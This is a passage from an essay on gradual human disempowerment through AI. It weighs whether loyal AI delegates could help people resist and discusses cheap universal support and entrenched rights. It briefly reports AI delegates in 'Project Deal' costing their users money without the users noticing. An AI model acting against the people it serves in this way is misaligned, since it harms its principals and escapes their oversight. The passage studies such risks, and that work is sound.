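Another reply is that people with loyal AI delegates would see the danger coming and could organise against it. This is possible, and delegates could make it much easier to follow a new law or join a campaign. But the employees in Project Deal didn't notice that their delegates were costing them money, and a gradual loss of political influence would be harder to spot than a low price for a bicycle. Delegates can also fail to act together when each serves one person, as the larger groups did in Paliskara and colleagues' tests.

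Looking after people may also become very cheap. If AI makes an economy many times richer, a small tax could support everyone, and a government would gain little by ending that support. This could secure people's income, but it would not give them a say in decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest against rules that rely on the goodwill of whoever enforces them. It is weaker if people, while institutions still need them, set up rules that are hard to undo, such as constitutional rights or broad ownership of computing power, with dividends and votes for the owners. Even these can be repealed or ignored, but someone would have to do it openly, which would give people a chance to resist.
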